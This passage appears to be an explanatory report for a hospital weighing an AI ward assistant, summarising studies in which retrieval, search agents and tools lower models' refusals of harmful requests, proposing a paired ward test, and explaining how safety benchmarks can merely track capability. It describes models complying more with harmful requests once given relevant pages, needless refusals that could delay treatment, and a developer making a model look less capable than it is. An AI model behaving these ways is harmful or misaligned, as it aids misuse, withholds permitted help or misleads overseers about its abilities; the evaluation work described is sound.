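Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another model to sort the refusals, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 85% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over answers that began like a refusal and then helped anyway. Software that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can easily mistake these answers for refusals.

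Judging harm was harder. Agreement between pairs of the three judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge, ShieldGemma, flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, while the other two flagged 14.8% and 16.2%, so relying on ShieldGemma alone would have made fraud seem hardly a problem. But all three judges showed similar patterns across the four conditions, which makes the comparison between conditions more trustworthy than any single percentage. An and colleagues relied on one judge for their main results, and it agreed with a second judge on 85% of the answers.

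### Agents that search

An agent is a model that can use tools and choose its own next steps, such as what to search for. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models on their own with the same models run as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web.

In their results, Llama 3.2-3B became more accurate but less safe when it retrieved text from Wikipedia. Its average score for factual answers rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, while its refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% on one set of harmful prompts and from 82% to 65% on another.

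Retrieving a single document was enough to cause most of the drop in refusals. Better search terms raised the share of relevant documents that the agent found from 16.8% to 49.7%, but had little effect on safety. On 250 harmless prompts, web access did not significantly change how harmful the answers were.

Refusal rates fell less in larger models. On the second set of harmful prompts, the refusal rate of the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, dropped from 82% to 24% when it became a Wikipedia agent. The 27-billion-parameter version dropped from 91% to 70%. The gap between model and agent persists at the larger size, as Yu, Stroebl and colleagues emphasise, but it is almost two thirds smaller.

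In their comparison, turning a model into an agent gave it tools and new instructions as well as documents, and any of these could have reduced the refusals. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these changes in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight open models 320 kinds of harmful request and scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | Average harm score |
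|---|---|
| No web page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Agent fetches the same relevant page | 2.66 |
| Agent fetches an unrelated page | 1.72 |

When the agent fetched a relevant page, the share of answers that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Most of the increase in the average score appeared even when the model had no tool and was given the text directly. Fetching an unrelated page caused no increase, so the instruction to fetch something can't be the main cause. The most important factor was whether the page covered the same subject as the request.

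Even pages that warned or argued against the behaviour raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, which suggests that a page about the subject prompted the model to use information from its training.

This result also helps explain the disagreement between An and colleagues and RAG-Safety-Bench. Three of the models in RAG-Safety-Bench were also in this study. Pages opposing the behaviour clearly raised harm in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 1.97 to 2.90, but made no reliable difference in Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B. RAG-Safety-Bench found the same split with documents on the same topic. The effect of safe documents seems to depend heavily on the model, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

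Excluding copyright requests, six commercial models, none newer than 2025, also became more harmful on average with opposing pages. The rise was very small for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than 0.1 points, but was 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An agent's own records can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases where harmless notes from an agent's earlier tasks turned a safe response into an unsafe one. A ward assistant that looked up how it had handled past questions would need testing with those records included.

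### What did make retrieval safer

If relevance causes the problem, removing it would make the search useless. Filtering the documents helped very little in *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025). *SafeSearch* first tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 919 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 16.2% of them on its own, 44.3% when the software always added search results, and 29.1% as an agent that could decide whether to search. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the agent's rate was 11.8%, close to the 10.5% for the model alone.

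The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter agent to answer factual questions correctly, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 32.4%. Removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered the rate only to 31.7%. When they instead trained the agent on both factual questions and harmful requests, penalising unsafe answers and unsafe searches, the rate fell to 2.2%. The agent's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stayed at 54.9%.

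A search agent can therefore be much safer than the model it started from, without losing accuracy. A vendor who had trained an agent against harmful answers could make a good claim about misuse, but the safety gain would come from that training, not from the search.

### Models from 2026

Most of these experiments used small open models or commercial models that are now old. The most relevant evidence on recent commercial models comes from *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tested tools for examining images instead of document search. The models received a harmful request with a picture and could zoom in, read text in the picture, label objects or run code.

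All 11 models in the main test refused less often when they had the tools. The share of requests that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, GPT-5.4's rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 27.1% to 31.4%. These relative increases are smaller than Llama-3-8B's thirtyfold increase with Wikipedia, but they start from much higher rates, and the requests were different.

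Takehi and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording explained the higher failure rate. Across five commercial models, the tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a short prompt and 4.2 points with a more structured one, so the wording made little difference. The researchers also replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.2% with the fake and 34.0% with the real tool, and they concluded that using a tool matters more than what it returns.

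This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that unrelated web pages do no harm, because the fake tool returned a picture that was still about the harmful request. Ruling out relevance would have required a tool that returned an unrelated picture.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of prompt wording and tools separately in eight open models. A system prompt encouraging the model to act as an agent had a small and inconsistent effect on refusals. Showing the models relevant tools lowered the refusal rate in all eight, by between 8.5 and 54.5 percentage points, even though the models were instructed to reply in conversation. The direction of this effect fits the other studies, but its size is uncertain because the scoring method also changed when the tools were added, from an AI judge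 of the text to a check for particular tool calls.

There is good reason to suspect that tools still weaken refusals somewhat in recent models, but the hospital can't tell from the image tests how a drug handbook would affect any of them.

### Running the test on the ward

The hospital can fill the gap for its own assistant. It should keep the model, the instructions, the filters and the requests the same, and change only the documents. Five conditions would cover the main possibilities:

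| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No documents | The baseline |
| Handbook, with the vendor's own search | What users would actually get |
| A page that contains the harmful information | Whether refusals hold when the answer is available |
| A page on the same drug without that information | Whether the topic alone weakens refusals |
| An unrelated page | Whether extra text or the change of task matters |

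The hospital should also run the same conditions with harmless questions, to check whether its model has the same problem as Gemma. Some of these questions should resemble the harmful ones, such as a nurse asking how to treat an overdose. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how documents with harmful content can make a model refuse a harmless question. On a ward, such a refusal could delay treatment.

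Measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests doesn't show how often it complies with harmful ones, or vice versa. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.032 between the two errors across 21 models. An assistant that needlessly refuses nurses' requests may still help a poisoner.

At least two AI judges should rate each answer, and a pharmacist should read the answers they disagree on, along with a sample of the rest. The pharmacist can tell a dangerous answer from one that only mentions a dangerous drug. For each refusal, someone should record whether the assistant refused because of what was asked or because it lacked the information.

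Because every request appears in both conditions, the hospital can compare the answers in pairs. Let b be the number of requests that get a harmful answer only with the handbook, c the number that get one only without it, and n the total. Then:

change in the rate of harmful answers = (b − c) ÷ n

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(b + c) ÷ n

Suppose that out of 500 harmful requests, 20 get a harmful answer only with the handbook and 6 only without it. The rate has risen by 14 ÷ 500, or 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of about 2 points either way. The handbook has probably made misuse easier, though perhaps only slightly. If the counts were 9 and 6, the rise would be 0.6 points with a margin of about 1.5, and the hospital couldn't tell whether anything had changed. A vendor would be wrong to call that result proof of safety, because a rise of two points would still be possible.

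The answers can also vary between runs, so the hospital should repeat the test a few times. It should test again whenever the vendor changes the model or the search, or someone adds a book to the collection.

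## Computing how closely a safety benchmark tracks capability

The vendor might switch to a larger model and cite its higher score on a published safety benchmark instead of running tests on the ward. The score may have risen only because the new model is more capable. Ren and colleagues developed a way to check a benchmark for this problem, and anyone with test results for about two dozen models can repeat it.

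### From many test results to one capability score

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability test. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). They call the table matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j.

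The next step is to standardise each column:

standardised score = (score − average for that test) ÷ standard deviation for that test

Every column then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without this step, a test on which the models range from 20% to 90% would count for much more than one on which they range from 70% to 80%.

Principal component analysis then finds a weight for each test. It looks for the weighted sum that spreads the models out the most, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Those weights are the first principal component, and a model's capability score is its weighted sum:

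capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on test 1, and w₁ is the weight of that test. Models that do well on one capability test mostly do well on the others, so the overall score behaves like an average that gives a little more weight to tests that correlate more strongly with the rest. Statistical software sometimes reverses the sign of every weight, and the user then has to flip them back, or the best model will get the lowest score.

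With only two tests, a reader can do the sum by hand, because two tests that agree with each other always get equal weights of 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Medical exam | Maths test | Exam, standardised | Maths, standardised | Capability score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 2 |
| C | 65 | 60 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
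| D | 70 | 40 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 4 |
| E | 55 | 20 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.12 | 5 |

The exam has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the maths test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Model D scores higher than model C on the exam, but C's lead in maths is large enough that C ranks higher overall.

In this example, the capability score captures 92.5% of the variation in the results. In the real data, it captured 70.8% for the chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have had no chat training. The remaining variation comes from differences between models that a single number can't capture.

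The real scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. Zero is the average of the chosen group, so the scores are meaningful only within it. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o in an appendix, they had to recalculate every model's score.

The main text describes a principal component analysis of the standardised scores, but according to an appendix, the code first computed rank correlations between the tests. Someone who follows only the main text could therefore get slightly different weights. This probably matters little, because the final step uses only the order of the models.

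### Comparing two rankings

The same models now take the safety benchmark. Its scores have to run in the direction where higher means safer, so a 30% success rate for attacks becomes a 70% failure rate. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the order of the models on the safety benchmark matches their order on capability:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. (The formula assumes no ties. Software handles ties by giving the tied models their average rank.)

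Suppose the hospital gives the five invented models a set of dosing questions and a set of requests for help with poisoning someone. It ranks the models on each set, with rank 1 going to the model that gives the most correct doses or refuses the most requests.

| Model | Capability rank | Dosing rank | d² | Refusal rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
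| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 22 |

For dosing, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9. For refusals, it is 1 − (6 × 22) ÷ (5 × 24), or −0.1. Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, here 90% for dosing and −10% for refusals. A vendor who replaced model D with model A would go from the worst dosing result of the five models to the best, but from the second-best refusal result to the second-worst.

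Five models are too few for a real study. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so unrelated rankings would correlate that strongly about 4% of the time. With 26 independent models, unrelated scores would give a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in twenty.

Ranks also don't show how much the scores differ. Ren and colleagues found that most models got around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs, so the order of the models hardly mattered. They therefore also looked at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as capability rises. A capability gain is easiest to present as safety progress on a benchmark with a high correlation and a steep slope.

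### What 26 chat models showed in 2024

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability tests with one another. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They also cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. They count anything below 40% as low, which happens to be close to the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from chance with 26 models.

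These are some of their results, a 2024 finding on 26 chat models with public weights:

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
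| Three bias tests | Little stereotyping or unequal treatment | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts meant to bypass refusals | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and GPQA all correlate with the capability score more strongly than two capability tests typically correlate with each other. GPQA is included as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues think some areas of safety research may be an example of the jangle fallacy, psychologists' term for assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

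A strongly negative correlation is also a close relationship, but it means safety scores fall as capability rises. More capable models know more about most subjects, including pathogens, so they score worse on WMDP. A vendor can't improve that score by switching to a larger model, which is why Ren and colleagues say the test isn't prone to safetywashing.

Scores on tests of what a model knows seem to relate to capability differently from scores on tests of what it tends to do. More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration. They did worse on the sycophancy test, which measures propensity, and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that score harmful and power-seeking behaviour, where the correlation with capability was −49.9%. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and propensity as a possible explanation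 but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

Tests of resistance to attack show why the warning is sensible. Some of them correlate with capability, even though withstanding trick inputs sounds like a separate skill from performing well on average. The jailbreak tests did roughly measure a separate skill, but ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool older models, had a capabilities correlation of 81.5%. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading rewordings to an ordinary language test, had a correlation of 65.5%. The correlation for the ordinary questions was 61.7%, so adding the attacks did nothing to separate robustness from capability.

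The jailbreak correlations were much more negative among the base models, ranging from −79.2% to −61.5%. Base models have had little or no training to refuse, so perhaps the more capable ones were better at producing the harmful text. If so, safety training would account for much of the difference between the two groups, though the study didn't test this.

### The same benchmark, scored differently

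A buyer can't tell from a benchmark's name alone whether it tracks capability, because the correlation can differ between versions of the same benchmark. TruthfulQA's 81.2% is for the multiple-choice version. When the chat models wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether the answers were true, the correlation was 32.8%, which is low by the study's standard. It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative. A weak model can be truthful as easily as a strong one by replying "I have no comment", but being both truthful and informative takes knowledge.

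This partly supports the critic of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, who doubted that TruthfulQA scores are good evidence of honesty. Most researchers who want to measure honesty need tests that separate it from factual knowledge.

Hallucination tests vary just as much. HaluEval, which asks models to recognise hallucinated answers, had an overall correlation with capability of 56.7% among chat models, but the figure was 89% for the dialogue part and 18.4% for the question-answering part. Ren and colleagues conclude that hallucination benchmarks are generally prone to safetywashing. That's fair for some of them, but a buyer would need to know which part of HaluEval a vendor had used.

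Half of the questions in BBQ, a well-known bias test, are ambiguous. For example, a short story mentions two people without saying which of them did something wrong, and the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. The other questions include the missing information, so a model only has to read carefully. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, compared with 76.8% for the others. BBQ includes the unambiguous questions as a comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

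The most relevant figure for the hospital may be the 89.7% correlation between the capability score and MedQA, the set of medical exam questions. Some of that correlation is automatic, because MedQA is one of the 12 tests that make up the score. Even so, a vendor's quiz about drug doses would probably behave more like a capability test than a test of refusals.

### Why the Brier score rewards accuracy

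A measure can track capability because of its formula, and the Brier score is a clear example. Researchers use it to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant states 100 doses, each with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

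Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence, and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The term with (p − c)² is the calibration error. The term with p(1 − p), called refinement, shrinks as the model's answers become more accurate, whatever confidence it reports.

Three invented models show the problem:

| Share of answers right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
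|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The models with 90% and 60% confidence are both perfectly calibrated, so the Brier score ranks them by accuracy alone. The overconfident model, which gives 100% confidence but is wrong one time in ten, also scores much better than the calibrated 60% model. A nurse deciding when to double-check a dose would get more useful warnings from the 60% model, though she would have to check far more often.

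An alternative is RMS calibration error, the square root of the calibration term alone. It is 0 for both calibrated models and 0.10 for the overconfident one, so it ranks the models by calibration.

The real results fit this explanation. Across the chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with RMS calibration error. For vision models identifying photographs, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. These correlations are with accuracy on the same questions, not with the overall capability score, so they shouldn't be ranked with the benchmarks above. RMS calibration error isn't always independent of accuracy, since on PIQA their correlation was 47.9%, above the 40% line.

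The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because a method that changes only the stated confidence doesn't affect accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will use it only for that. In early work on how well vision models handle corrupted images, researchers proposed metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work returned to metrics that didn't. Once a safety score becomes popular, there is a lot of pressure to raise it in whatever way is easiest. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer a measure like RMS calibration error, whose formula already controls for accuracy.

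### What Ren and colleagues recommend

They recommend that people who create safety benchmarks report each one's capabilities correlation and look for safety properties that don't simply rise with capability. In their view, developers should avoid claiming improved safety unless they have made differential progress, and shouldn't cite a highly correlated benchmark as evidence of it. They also want researchers to repeat the calculation regularly, because new training methods can change the results. Later audits have begun to repeat it.

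They also advise researchers on choosing what to work on. If a real safety property improves as models get more capable, the next generation will probably have more of it anyway, so researchers may do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. Sycophancy would be one candidate. This advice is reasonable for a research funder but less useful to a hospital, which has to treat patients with the models available now.

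### Choosing the measure of capability

A capabilities correlation depends on the measure of capability. Anyone can recompute the first principal component, but it requires a result for every model on every test. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models such as GPT-4o because the standard software couldn't get the probabilities it needed from them. Their 12 tests are also too easy to separate today's best models.

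Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeated the analysis on newer tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, compared with 70.8% for the older chat models. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, has the largest weight in this component, which is further evidence that GPQA is a capability test. A weaker second component picks out models that are good at operating software but worse at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

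That second component is relevant to what "general capability" means. It may be one underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or many separate abilities that developers pay to improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. If the abilities are separate, a safety benchmark could track capability just because the developers with the most money spend some of it on safety.

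#### Training compute

Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimated it with a standard formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

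Training compute is a useful check on the capability score because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tests. The results were mostly the same with either measure. Compute had a correlation of 83.1% with TruthfulQA, 77.2% with GPQA and −66.8% with sycophancy. Among base models, compute and the capability score had a rank correlation of 96.5%. However, developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their compute figures, and the estimates covered only 21 of the 26 chat models. Training methods also improve, so a new model can be more capable than an old one that used the same compute.

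#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the need for a complete table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to one half. They estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary test with difficulty 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

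Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That's less than a fifth of the possible combinations, but two models can be placed on the same scale without scores on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. The method uses no information about compute or release dates. It assumes that capability is a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

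Epoch AI also measured how closely 17 benchmarks agree and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. This is fairly close to the older 67.5% average that Ren and colleagues used as a yardstick. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, but only 0.46 with one of them.

Epoch AI warns that the choice of models can inflate these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. A vendor could therefore make a rival's safety benchmark appear to merely track capability by including a few very old models, while someone defending the benchmark could lower the figure by using only models released in the same few months.

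#### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, which can be measured without any tests of skill, to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The aim was to limit how capable models may become before people can understand and monitor them well enough, but perplexity could also be used to check safety benchmarks.

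Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity would be 0.77. A lower log-perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

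*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a later model, which began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, at about 0.76. The measure still distinguishes between models that have mastered the usual tests.

The main objection to the measure is that it covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December reply to the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) called the measure an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave honestly. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on the measure would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train models.

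Perplexity can miss substantial differences in capability, even between models from the same company. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens.

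The gap also appears outside OpenAI. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares perplexity with the Epoch index for 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, the index still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the overall trend of 13.3 points. The result was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models.

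This is a serious flaw for anyone judging a safety claim. Suppose a vendor replaces GPT-4o with o3 and the assistant makes fewer factual errors. Most of the improvement could come from o3's better reasoning, which is a general capability. But the two models are about equally capable when measured by perplexity, so the improvement would look like differential safety progress.

A developer could also make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice something this crude but think subtler versions are likely. They still support limiting perplexity as one measure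 among several, because a limit can slow development even if perplexity doesn't fully measure capability.

The hospital would do better with an index built from test scores. It could run its dosing questions and its poisoning requests on about 25 models released over a year or two, look up each model in the Epoch index, and calculate the two rank correlations in a spreadsheet. If the vendor's favourite safety benchmark is one of the tests in the index, the hospital should first refit the index without it, because otherwise it would partly be comparing the benchmark with itself.

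## What a capability correlation does and does not show

Suppose the hospital tests 25 models and finds that scores on its dosing questions have a rank correlation of 0.85 with capability, while scores on its poisoning requests, which test refusal, have a rank correlation of 0.1. These correlations don't show that the dosing test is worthless as a safety test or that the refusal test is sound.

### What a high correlation leaves open

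A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. Ren and colleagues steer researchers towards problems that better models won't solve, but a hospital choosing a model today should still give the dosing results a lot of weight.

Some tests are also supposed to track capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study, distinguishes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether models have reached some level of ability, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers try to raise the score. Its criticism applies to hill-climbing benchmarks. It would be odd if more capable models didn't do better on a test meant to detect whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

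A high correlation can even result from successful safety research. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should work better as developers use more computing power on them. One of its examples is debate between AI assistants, where a longer debate should make people more confident that they are encouraging honesty. If such a method worked and every developer adopted it, the models with the most computing power would probably be the most honest, and a good honesty benchmark would correlate strongly with capability.

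Ren and colleagues suggest judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, because researchers could then move on to other problems. But a technique that does this also makes the correlation harder to use for detecting safetywashing. The correlation looks the same whether safety improved as a by-product of capability or because developers applied a good safety method to their best models.

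More worryingly, a test may track capability because it fails to measure the intended safety property. The hospital might ask the assistant whether it is wrong to leave mistakes out of a log. More capable models would be better at recognising the expected answer, so scores would rise with capability even if those models falsified more logs. In a footnote, adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark highly correlated with capability may not capture how a safety property could diverge from capability.

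### What a low correlation leaves open

A benchmark that scored models at random would be useless, yet its correlation with capability would be near zero. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation is not evidence that a benchmark is good.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a real example. They audited four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the tests, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. The right answer is "unsafe" for 301 of them, or 52.7%. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

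F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a hospital reviewed its assistant's work with a program that always answers "unsafe", the program would flag every record. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

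The same answers can produce other scores, and the choice of score changes the correlation with capability, measured here by MMLU:

| R-Judge score | What it measures | Correlation with MMLU | Always "unsafe" | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Precision and recall for unsafe records | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
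| Specificity | Share of safe records that the model judges safe | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

A buyer who wanted the score least related to capability would choose specificity, but a program that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy is the only one of the three that gives neither program an advantage, and it correlates strongly with capability, which makes sense because recognising a dangerous action takes some skill.

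On AgentHarm, another test in the audit, an incompetent model can look safe. The test gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each task it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. A buyer can't tell from that score whether the model refused the tasks or tried and failed. In R-Judge, the same model labeled only 4% of the safe records as safe.

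### Different models and changes to one model

A capabilities correlation is calculated across different models, so it doesn't measure how a safety technique changes a particular model. In the *SafeSearch* experiment described earlier, training a search agent against harmful answers made them much rarer without reducing its accuracy on trivia. That result would be good evidence for the technique even if harmful answers closely tracked capability across the industry. Conversely, choosing a benchmark with a low correlation doesn't prove that a technique made differential progress. A vendor still has to measure the technique's effect on both safety and capability in the same model.

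Ren and colleagues accept that comparisons on one model can work, as with the Brier score, and note that researchers who study how to detect unusual inputs commonly hold the model constant. But they doubt that such norms last once a benchmark becomes popular. Their doubt seems reasonable for a whole research field, but a hospital has more control because it can reject a comparison in which the vendor changed the model.

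The size of the change matters too. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a reader called nostalgebraist questioned why the study mentioned both the correlation and the slope, since they are closely related. For an ordinary straight-line fit:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores ÷ standard deviation of capability scores)

Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 1 and its correlation with safety scores is 0.8. If the safety scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope is 1.6 points. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the slope is 16 points. Once the correlation is known, the slope adds only the spread of the safety scores, which nostalgebraist thought would be clearer to report directly.

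The study's co-author adamk largely agreed. If models of very different capability all score within a few points of each other, a technique that raises the score by 20 points will stand out, no matter how strongly scores correlate with capability. But adamk added that scores can be close together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality.

### Newer models have more of everything

Another commenter, shash42, raised what may be the most serious objection to the method. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given newer models more safety training. The two could then rise together without either causing the other. Six invented models show how this can happen:

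| Model | Year | Capability score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 55% |
| B | 2024 | 50 | 60% |
| C | 2024 | 60 | 50% |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 85% |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 90% |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80% |

The rank correlation between capability and refusals is 0.66 across all six models but −0.5 within each year. The positive overall correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two years, perhaps because developers improved their refusal training in between. The most capable model in each year refused the least, but someone who saw only the overall figure might expect more capable models to refuse more.

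shash42 also pointed out another way to manipulate the figure through the choice of models: including more models with special safety training could lower the correlation.

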